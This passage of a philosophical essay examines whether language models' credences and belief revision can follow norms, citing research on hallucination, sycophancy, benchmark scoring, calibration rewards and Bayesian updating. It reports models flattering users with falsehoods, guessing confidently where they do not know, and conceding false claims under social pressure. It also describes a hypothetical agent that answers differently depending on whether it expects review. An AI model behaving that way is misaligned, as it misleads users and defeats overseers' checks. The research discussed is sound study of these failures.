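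error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − V/E − δ

V is the number of possible valid statements and E is the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and their frequency in the text. Birthdays have no pattern that a model could learn. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so V/E is tiny, and pre-training tends to make δ small. If the model sorts 10% of birthday claims wrongly, about 20% or more of the claims it produces will therefore be false.

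Kalai and colleagues also show how to estimate the error rate from the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear only once indicates how much the text has left out.

The proof weakens the function view less than one might expect, because it is about a model's output, whereas Hofweber and colleagues were concerned with the standard for its internal states. A model that has never come across someone's birthday might give each date a probability of about 1/365, which is a sensible credence. A falsehood appears only when a program picks one of the dates and prints it.

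More seriously, pre-training doesn't treat the invented date as a failure. "I don't know when she was born" would be true, but obituaries seldom contain that sentence, so pre-training makes the model unlikely to write it.

Matching the text can still produce good credences on subjects where the text usually gives the right answer. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4, a 2023 model, answering multiple-choice questions. After pre-training, the probabilities it gave to the options closely matched how often those options were right. The match was worse after *reinforcement learning*, in which developers adjust a model to produce outputs that earn more reward.

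### Pleasing the raters

When developers fine-tune a model on human ratings, they reward answers that people approve of. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested whether people approve of the truth when a user has a misconception, by comparing answers that explained the mistake with *sycophantic* ones that convincingly agreed with the user. People sometimes preferred the sycophantic answer, and a preference model, the kind of model that scores answers during fine-tuning, sometimes scored it higher.

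The researchers used a preference model's scores to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, so their experiment measures how well raters resist unusually persuasive falsehoods. Such falsehoods matter most here because fine-tuning also searches for answers that score well.

In an experiment from *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 people each made five choices between a falsehood and an uninformative truth. They picked the falsehood in 273 of the 400 choices, or about 68%. Raters with these preferences would reward a chat model for making up an interaction between two drugs instead of saying something true but useless. However, the participants had no helpful truth to choose. Those who picked the truthful answer were also better at judging whether sentences in it were true, so some of the others may not have noticed they had picked a falsehood.

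Experiments with specially written answers don't measure how often this happens in ordinary ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The paper concludes that parts of these collections can contain pressure to agree, depending on factors such as the subject and how researchers collected the ratings.

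If that's right, fine-tuning on ratings may give a model different functions on different subjects. Raters can look up a drug's maximum dose, so they will mostly approve an answer about it because it is true. This is less plausible for advice about a quarrel with a friend. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites evidence that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about personal relationships. A chat model's function could therefore be to give correct answers about doses but agreeable ones about quarrels.

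### Rewarding right answers

Developers can avoid relying on raters' opinions by checking answers against a key, which seems closer to rewarding truth. But the usual scheme gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or no answer.

Suppose someone asks a model for the maximum daily dose of a rare drug. Its best guess is 40 mg, with a credence of 0.2. If it guesses, it earns 0.2 points on average, and if it admits that it doesn't know, it earns nothing. Guessing can never lower its score, however unsure it is. Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. The same guess has an expected score of 0.2 − 3 × 0.8, or −2.2. With a credence of p, the expected score is

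p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is above zero only if p is more than 0.75. More generally, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes it worth answering only when the model's credence is above t. For a threshold of 0.9, the penalty would be 9 points.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave it only partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), their follow-up article in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy score was slightly lower.

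They also tried a simple precaution on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject the precaution.

Developers may not train models directly on these benchmarks, but they use the scores to choose data, network designs and training methods, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A company that builds several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score is also selecting among rival items, as Garson's account of function requires.

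None of this rewards false beliefs. To guess well, a model has to identify the answer most likely to be right, so training should favor internal states that rank the possible answers accurately. But the score for answering "40 mg" is the same whether the model's credence in it is 0.2 or 0.9. Right-or-wrong grading therefore supports the claim that a model's best answer has the function of being true, but no such claim about its confidence. It also rewards the model for asserting things it has little confidence in.

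A fixed penalty of 3 points would help only slightly, since the model would only need to register whether its credence was above or below 0.75. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a test can use many different penalties. To do well at all of them, a model would need internal states that distinguish many degrees of confidence. If developers trained models this way, those states could acquire the function of matching how often the model is right.

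### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also score confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence, q, that the answer was right. Its reward was

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

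p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model's stated confidence equals p, and any other figure lowers the reward. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns an average of 0.64 with a stated confidence of 0.8, 0.60 with a confidence of 1, and 0.55 with a confidence of 0.5. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for a right answer is essential because a model rewarded only for accurate confidence could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods allowed this.

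The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

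| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for confidence too | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, as one would expect if it stated near-certainty in every answer. Its calibration error was lower than the pre-trained model's, apparently because it got more answers right rather than because it stated lower confidence. This isn't surprising, since its reward didn't depend on its stated confidence.

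Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on confidence had an error of 0.09 even without this step, so most of the improvement seems to come from the reward.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether the model's confidences were coherent. When only one answer can be right, the confidences a model assigns to different answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. To check this, they had the model answer the same question several times and added up its average confidence in each different answer. On HotpotQA, the sums clustered around 1, although the reward had never compared one answer's confidence with another's. On unfamiliar datasets, the sums were often above 1, but still closer to 1 than those of the model rewarded only for right answers.

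This fits the idea that coherence follows from aiming at accuracy. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.8 that two drugs interact. A model trained this way gets the highest expected reward by answering "yes" with confidence 0.8 when asked whether they interact, and "no" with confidence 0.8 when asked whether they don't. Its credences would then be 0.8 that they interact and 0.2 that they don't, instead of 0.8 and 0.5, even though nobody had trained it to be coherent.

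Scoring confidence is the best support defenders of the function view have for saying that a model's credences are supposed to match the truth. But the experiment used one small model, and its calibration error on unfamiliar datasets was still 0.21. An answer also counted as right only if it exactly matched the text in the answer key, so a true answer in different words counted as wrong. The model therefore learned to estimate how likely its answer was to match the key.

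### What evaluators would accept

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether feedback on a system's answers can ensure that it reports what it believes, including about things its evaluators can't check. They imagine training a system to tell whether pieces of computer code are correct, using examples that an engineer has labeled without error. The system could learn to call code correct when it is correct, or when the engineer would say it is. Both policies get perfect scores in training, but they give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call a system that follows the second policy an *evaluation simulator*.

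They prove two results about such systems. First, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every "robustly capable" system is an evaluation simulator. (A robustly capable system does as well as possible, by the measure it was trained on, however its circumstances change.) Second, training may produce the simulator instead of an honest system even if the evaluator would make mistakes only in circumstances outside training, as long as the training method doesn't favor any one of the systems that are equally capable in training.

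The first result suggests that if raters regularly approve flattering falsehoods, more capable models will tend to learn to produce them. This is at most a tendency, because no real model is robustly capable. The second result doesn't establish how often training would produce a simulator. Real training methods may also favour one of two equally successful policies, perhaps because it is simpler. For code, checking what a program does might be simpler than predicting what an engineer would overlook, but the opposite might be true for medical advice. Friedl and colleagues show that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty under these conditions, but it could still usually produce honesty.

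The function view faces a related problem, because rewards that fit both policies equally well can't determine what the system is for, though the mechanism that produced the rewarded behavior might. Suppose one network labels code by working out what the code does, and another by representing which bugs engineers tend to miss. Training kept the first network's mechanism because working out what code does led to the right labels, and nothing in that network represents the engineer, so it is reasonable to say its function is to detect faulty code. The same rewards could therefore give two networks different functions, and we would have to look inside them to tell which function each had. Looking inside won't help if a network relies on a crude cue that is equally good for detecting bugs and for predicting the engineer.

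Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, describes similar gaps between what scientists want to know and what they train their systems to do. One example is AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training objective rewarded accurate shapes but not an understanding of how proteins fold. Boge doesn't find this very worrying, because researchers knew what they were giving up and there is some evidence that AlphaFold2 learned relevant physics anyway. When other scientists gave it possible shapes for a protein, without the evolutionary data it normally uses, its confidence in a shape was closely related to how near that shape was to the real one.

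He thinks it is worse when nobody notices the gap. Physicists trained networks to compress and reconstruct images of ordinary particle jets, hoping that the networks would fail on unusual jets and so reveal new physics. Early results were promising, but when Finke and colleagues instead trained a network on the "unusual" images and treated the ordinary ones as anomalies, it could not detect them. The "unusual" images had simply been more complex, and the objective had rewarded the networks for reconstructing bright pixels.

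The same distinction applies to language models, although these cases don't involve them. A developer who gives points only for right answers can easily see that the score ignores confidence, but one whose raters approve persuasive falsehoods may think the ratings reward truth. AlphaFold2, like the network that learned to represent the Othello board, is also a reason not to assume that a system learns only what its objective mentions.

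### Reading the function from the errors

The errors a model makes can help show what training selected for:

| What training selected for | Errors to expect |
|---|---|
| Matching text | Common misconceptions and invented details about rare subjects, varying with the kind of document |
| Approval | Mistakes that lean towards what the user believes or hopes |
| Right-or-wrong scores | Confident guesses on questions where the model could have said that it didn't know |
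| Evaluators' verdicts | The evaluators' own mistakes, especially on questions they can't check |
| Truth | Mistakes where the evidence is thin or misleading, with lower confidence where it is thin |

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tests for sycophancy by taking questions that a model answers correctly even when the options are swapped, and checking whether a user's wrong opinion changes its answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models yield to users more often when their first answer was wrong, which could reflect uncertainty. But models also abandon some correct answers, which is better evidence that training rewarded agreement.

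Errors alone can't show whether training selected a model for truth. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, and a model selected for truth might likewise flatter users because something went wrong. Checking the developer's records would help. If flattering falsehoods earned high scores during training, the model is probably doing what training selected it to do.

For the hospital's agent, researchers could look for drug pairs that pharmacists usually misjudge and leave them out of its training. If the agent cleared the same dangerous pairs as the pharmacists, it might have learned to predict their verdicts, but it might also have been misled by the old studies that misled them. A better test would use pairs that pharmacists get wrong only because they haven't read a recent trial. The researchers would give the agent the trial and use other pairs to check that it could understand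 such reports. If it still cleared the dangerous pairs when it expected pharmacists to review its work, but flagged them when it expected a check against patients' later health, it would be using the trial to identify dangerous pairs and then giving whichever answer its evaluator would accept.

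## Whether AI systems follow norms when they revise beliefs

Suppose a hospital's AI agent reads a report about two drugs and becomes more confident that they interact. It may have responded to what the report describes, or it might have responded the same way to any document that mentioned both drugs. The difference matters because a norm for revising beliefs seems to bind only a system that can change its confidence because the evidence supports the change.

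### Bayes' rule

The best-known norm of revision tells a believer how far to move. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the drugs interact (p) and then reads that a patient collapsed after taking both (E). Such a report has a probability of 0.4 if the drugs interact and 0.1 if they don't. Bayes' rule gives the agent's new credence:

cr(p given E) = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.8

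The top line is the probability that the drugs interact and such a report appears. The bottom line is the probability that such a report appears at all. Probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 would give the same answer, because only the ratio matters, and the report would still be four times as likely if the drugs interact as if they don't.

The rule has several testable consequences. Text that is equally likely whether or not the drugs interact should leave the credence at 0.5. A second, independent report of the same strength should raise it from 0.8 to about 0.94, but a copy of the first report should leave it at 0.8. The order in which the agent reads the reports shouldn't affect its final credence. However, the rule doesn't set the starting credence. An agent that began at 0.1 would follow the rule equally well by moving to only about 0.31 after the first report.

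### What counts as evidence for a language model

Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms like this one don't yet apply to language models, even those fine-tuned for truthfulness. People get evidence by observing the world or learning from others, and it is unclear what evidence would be for a model that can't perceive anything. Developers can change a model's beliefs by training it further or editing its weights, but the model isn't then revising its beliefs in response to reasons. Norms of coherence still apply to whatever beliefs the model has afterwards.

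The point about evidence is less convincing for a model that reads documents while people are using it. If people get evidence by learning from others, it is hard to see why a pharmacist gets evidence from reading a case report but a chat model that processes the same words does not. The pharmacist can check the report against what she sees in patients, but she accepts most of what she knows about drug interactions without ever having seen one.

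An agent can also look for evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes language models that try to identify an unknown protein by choosing experiments, seeing the results and stating new probabilities. What a model writes can't determine the result of an experiment, just as what the hospital's agent writes can't determine what is already in a patient's record. Looking for evidence this way serves much of the same purpose as perception, although it isn't perception, since the facts can contradict what the system expected.

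### Changes in a conversation and changes to the weights

The complaint about outside interference concerns changes to a model's weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. When a user pastes in a report, it becomes part of the model's *context*, the text the model is currently processing. This changes the model's internal activity and therefore the probabilities of its answers. Its credence can thus rise from 0.5 to 0.8 after it processes the report, without an engineer changing the model.

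Fixed weights don't rule out belief revision, though a sceptic could say that the model hasn't revised anything and only gives one answer for a short text and another for a longer one. An ideal Bayesian is fixed in the same way. She could write down today what she would believe after reading any possible report, and she would still revise her beliefs when a report arrived.

More troubling, a model that raises its confidence from 0.5 to 0.8 in one conversation will start the next at 0.5 again. If the same believer takes part in both conversations, its confidence has dropped without any new evidence, which violates Bayes' rule. If each conversation has its own believer, none of them has done anything wrong, but each learns little. An agent avoids this problem if it keeps notes between tasks and reads them.

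Earlier research concentrated on editing a model's weights. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) examined attempts to change single facts in a model, which other researchers had treated as a form of belief revision. It listed twelve open problems, including that some edits have many unknown consequences. For example, if engineers edit a model to believe that two drugs interact, it is unclear what the model should believe about the doctors who prescribed them together. Hofweber and colleagues report that the updating methods of the time fell far short of an ideal Bayesian.

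In 2023, Betz and Richardson found a way to change a model's weights with less outside intervention. They trained small models on an artificial language that could only describe the order of 200 objects. The models then wrote texts expressing their own provisional beliefs and trained on those texts. When the researchers introduced a new piece of evidence, this self-training also changed related beliefs, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The researchers' program still ran the training, but the models wrote the material, so the process looks more like working out the consequences of a discovery than like having beliefs edited from outside.

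### Updating on evidence in the prompt

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested how evidence in a prompt affects a model's confidence. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, for an answer to each question and their confidence in it. Sometimes the prompt also contained a passage that supported the right answer, a version of it with false statements in place of the true ones, or a passage that belonged to a different question. In a further condition, it contained the true passage together with some false statements. On trivia questions, the models' average confidence and accuracy were as follows:

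| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo: confidence | GPT-3.5 Turbo: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 84.6% | 0.92 | 94.0% |
| True | 0.92 | 87.9% | 0.93 | 96.0% |
| Conflicting | 0.80 | 70.2% | 0.87 | 86.0% |
| Irrelevant | 0.69 | 69.8% | 0.88 | 93.5% |
| True and conflicting | 0.93 | 86.9% | 0.93 | 95.5% |

Both models became more confident when they had true evidence, as they should. The clearest fault was that irrelevant evidence, which should change nothing, lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence more than the false statements did, and its accuracy fell by almost 15 percentage points.

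The results for conflicting evidence are harder to interpret, because each figure is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and that answer may have changed after the evidence was presented. On school mathematics problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The model may have accepted the answer that the false working led to. That would be a mathematical mistake but not necessarily a violation of Bayes' rule, since a believer who trusts a misleading source can obey the rule and still become confident in a falsehood. To test whether a model follows the rule, researchers have to measure its credence in the same claim before and after the evidence.

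In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models the results of a series of flips of a biased coin and compared their predictions with those of an ideal Bayesian. The models often started with a poor estimate of the bias, but broadly updated it as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining error came from the starting estimate, so by this measure a model can be badly wrong about the coin and still revise its beliefs well.

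In a harder test, Filbry and colleagues invented classes of proteins with made-up names and randomly chosen properties, so that no model could have read about them in training. Every model started from the same prior probabilities. After each experiment, the researchers calculated what an ideal Bayesian would believe given the results the model had seen. Models that answered without first reasoning in writing generally violated Bayes' rule. Recent models that could reason computed the right probabilities exactly in the simpler cases and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also write and run code, they came close to the right answer even where no exact formula exists.

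GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with irrelevant passages is therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do. But the designers of an invented world decide how likely each result is, while the hospital's agent would have to estimate for itself how much more likely a case report is if two drugs interact. It would have to base that estimate on what it knows about patients, illnesses and the people who write case reports, and the estimate could be bad even if the agent's arithmetic were perfect.

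### Giving way without evidence

Revising beliefs well also means keeping them when nothing relevant has happened. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026), a user tries to talk language models out of five claims, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The user appeals to friendship and trust, argues that a model can't really know anything, and exploits what the model has already conceded, but never offers evidence against the claim itself. Sokol and colleagues ran the same 20 messages five times for each model and claim, using eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026.

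Every model eventually gave way, the older ones typically within three to eight turns. DeepSeek Reasoner, for example, accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after the user argued that friends should trust each other. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship but yielded to philosophical arguments. They conceded that their confidence only reflected patterns in their training text, applied this to the claim in question, and then dropped the claim.

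These results show that models can give way, but they don't measure how often. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it accepted the falsehood or suspended judgement in at least one of the five runs. They didn't test people, so we can't say whether a person would have done better.

By Bayes' rule, the appeal to friendship should have no effect, because a user is no more likely to make it if Barcelona is the capital than if Madrid is. The philosophical arguments are harder to dismiss, because evidence that a model's training is unreliable would be a reason for the model to be less confident. But having learned from text isn't such evidence by itself, and it is no more a reason to doubt the shape of the Earth than to doubt anything else the model has learned. At most, it could justify suspending judgement, not saying that the Earth is flat. The models could also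 have kept their original claim while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument, but according to Sokol and colleagues, none of them did this at the point where they gave way.

Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, measured how often models give way to philosophical arguments. They wrote 40 questions, generated another 50 automatically, and compared each model's answer to the question alone with its answer after a user cited, for example, an ancient sceptic or a Buddhist argument that there is no self. Across eight set-ups, the share of answers that shifted at least partly ranged from 23.3% for Nemotron 3 Super to 86.7% for Ministral 8B. The share that reversed completely ranged from 1.1% to 12.2%.

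Another language model labeled whether each answer had shifted. Its labels matched a human annotator's about 78% of the time, and two humans' labels matched on only 70% of a smaller sample, so concessions are hard to tell from shifts. Only 20 of the questions were factual. Many of the others concerned ethics or the model's own nature, and a philosophical argument may be a good reason to change one's answer to those questions.

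A model that always repeated its first answer would get a perfect score in both experiments. Suppose a chat model has raised its confidence from 0.5 to 0.8 after reading the case report. In one conversation, the user insists that the drugs are safe and says that a friend would believe him. In another, he shows the model a notice saying that the report's author invented the patient. A model that responds to evidence should stay at about 0.8 in the first conversation and return to about 0.5 in the second. Using both conversations would therefore catch models that give in to pressure as well as models that never revise their answers.

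### Training a model to update

Google researchers have tried to teach models to update their beliefs better. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that, without special training, models often rely on simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest option, instead of learning what a particular user wants. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate an ideal Bayesian and concluded that the models could apply the skill to new subjects.

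*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of language models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the model must infer from the user's choices how much each of these matters to them. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared three versions of Gemma 2, a model with nine billion weights. One had no special training, one was trained on the flights that users chose, and one was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian.

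| Training | Agreement with the ideal Bayesian | Success when researchers changed the model's internal belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | Near chance (33%) | – |
| Users' real choices | 69% | 52% |
| An ideal Bayesian's recommendations | 84% | 77% |

Training on the true answers probably worked less well than training on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations because, after one or two rounds, the evidence still fits several different users. The flight that this user chose depends partly on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet, whereas the Bayesian's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far. Rewarding a system for being right therefore differs from rewarding it for believing what its evidence supports, and a developer who wants the second may have to train for it separately.

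The last column shows whether the models' estimates of the user's preferences affected their recommendations. Tsvilodub and colleagues could read these estimates from the internal activity of both specially trained models. They replaced part of that activity with a pattern that represented a different preference, such as a strong dislike of long flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, it should. Chance would give a score of 50%. The model that had learned from the ideal Bayesian scored much higher, while the other model's recommendations hardly depended on the estimates. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

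One of these models barely uses the information it holds about the user, while the other uses at least some of its information. Nobody could have discovered this from the recommendations alone. Tsvilodub and colleagues still deny that the better model is a genuine Bayesian decision maker. The change worked only when they made it across many words and several layers of the network, and even then it didn't always work.

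### Conforming and following

A system that always conforms to Bayes' rule may still not be following it, because following the rule means changing credences for the reasons behind it. A model could conform by luck, or because its developers had prepared it for the exact cases in a test. It could also follow the rule and still make mistakes, as people do when they are tired.

The engineers in the first section made the agent conform by rescaling its credences, but the agent took no part in the correction. Filbry and colleagues' models also relied on a program for some of their answers, but their case is different. A pharmacist who uses a calculator still follows Bayes' rule if she works out how strong the evidence is and enters the numbers for that reason. Likewise, if an agent writes its own code to weigh a trial, the code is part of how it responds to the trial.

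Millière (2025) doubts that current training produces more than conformity to norms. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* argues that developers reinforce shallow habits of behaviour without giving models the ability to reason about conflicts between norms. Someone can then defeat one norm by appealing to another, for example by setting honesty against avoiding harm. The paper is about misuse, but the user who told DeepSeek Reasoner that friends trust each other similarly set friendliness against accuracy. A model that understood why it should be accurate could have recognised that being friendly doesn't require agreeing about the capital of Spain.

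The newer models' resistance to such appeals is some evidence against the charge, but it could be a new habit that covers only familiar kinds of pressure. Sokol and colleagues suggest testing whether the resistance extends to arguments and claims that developers haven't prepared the model for.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a more general test, in which *meta-reflection* distinguishes commitment to a norm from mere conformity. Meta-reflection is a system's capacity to change its strategy when its limitations change, so that it keeps doing as well as those limitations allow. Suppose the hospital's agent usually reads every trial in full, and the engineers cut the amount of text it can process to a tenth. An agent committed to accurate credences would switch to reading the methods and results and taking notes, while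 one without that commitment might keep reading from the first page until it ran out of room.

Commitments can also be stronger or weaker. A vegan who would eat meat only to avoid starving has a stronger commitment than one who would also eat it to be polite. Fleig-Goldstein counts the text in a model's context among its limitations, so one could count pressure from a user as a limitation too. If a newer model gives way to philosophical arguments but not to appeals to friendship, and its predecessor gives way to both, the newer one has the stronger commitment to accuracy. This seems a better description than saying that only the newer model follows the norm.

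This test doesn't require anyone to find beliefs or desires inside the system, but it may be too easy to pass. A chess program that searches fewer moves ahead when short on time adapts its strategy to its limitations, and Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system with this capacity for winning at chess is committed to winning. Yet few people would criticize the program for lacking commitment when it lost. A system could also be meta-reflective about flattery, finding new ways to please users as the old ones stopped working. Adaptability shows that a system keeps pursuing something, but further tests are needed to show that it is pursuing accuracy.

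### Does following a norm require the concept of a reason?

One could object that none of these tests is enough, because a believer follows a norm only if she has the concept of a reason and recognizes the evidence as one. A pharmacist can do this, since she can say that the case report is a reason to think the drugs interact and that the notice about the invented patient takes that reason away.

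A dog can't give reasons for what it believes, but it runs to the door when its owner picks up the lead and loses interest when he hangs the lead up and sits down. A two-year-old who sees a biscuit go into a tin will look for it there, then look elsewhere if the tin is empty. It is natural to say that both change their minds because of what they have seen. If following a norm required the concept of a reason, we would have to say that they only behave as though they change their minds for that reason.

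The requirement may also be impossible to meet. If the pharmacist must first judge that the report is a reason and then infer that she should be more confident, she could make that inference well or badly. She would therefore need another judgement about what supports the inference, and then another about that one. At some point she has to respond to a reason without first thinking of it as a reason, and the dog and the child may do this from the start.

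They need the right kind of causal sensitivity, which a smoke alarm lacks. The child's belief about the biscuit depends on many kinds of evidence, including what she sees and what people tell her, and it changes when something undermines that evidence. This sensitivity comes in degrees, and she will make mistakes that an adult wouldn't.

The concept of a reason may still matter for accountability. Fleig-Goldstein quotes the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that anyone committed to a norm must be ready to criticize herself, or accept criticism, when she fails to live up to it. The two-year-old can't yet do that with her beliefs, so she might have reasons to believe things, and follow them, before anyone can hold her to account for ignoring them.

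Language models are unusual in how well they can talk about reasons, but this ability is weak evidence that they follow those reasons. A chat model can state Bayes' rule and explain why friendship has no bearing on geography, then change its answer to a geography question because a user appeals to friendship. We therefore have to test it much as we would test the dog, by changing the evidence and observing how it responds. Suppose the hospital's agent raised its credence after the case report, kept it there when given a second copy or when a doctor insisted, and returned to 0.5 when it learned that the patient was invented. If it did the same with drugs and documents unlike any in its training, and its verdicts depended on those credences, we would have at least as much reason to say that it follows a norm of revision as we have for the child who looks for the biscuit.
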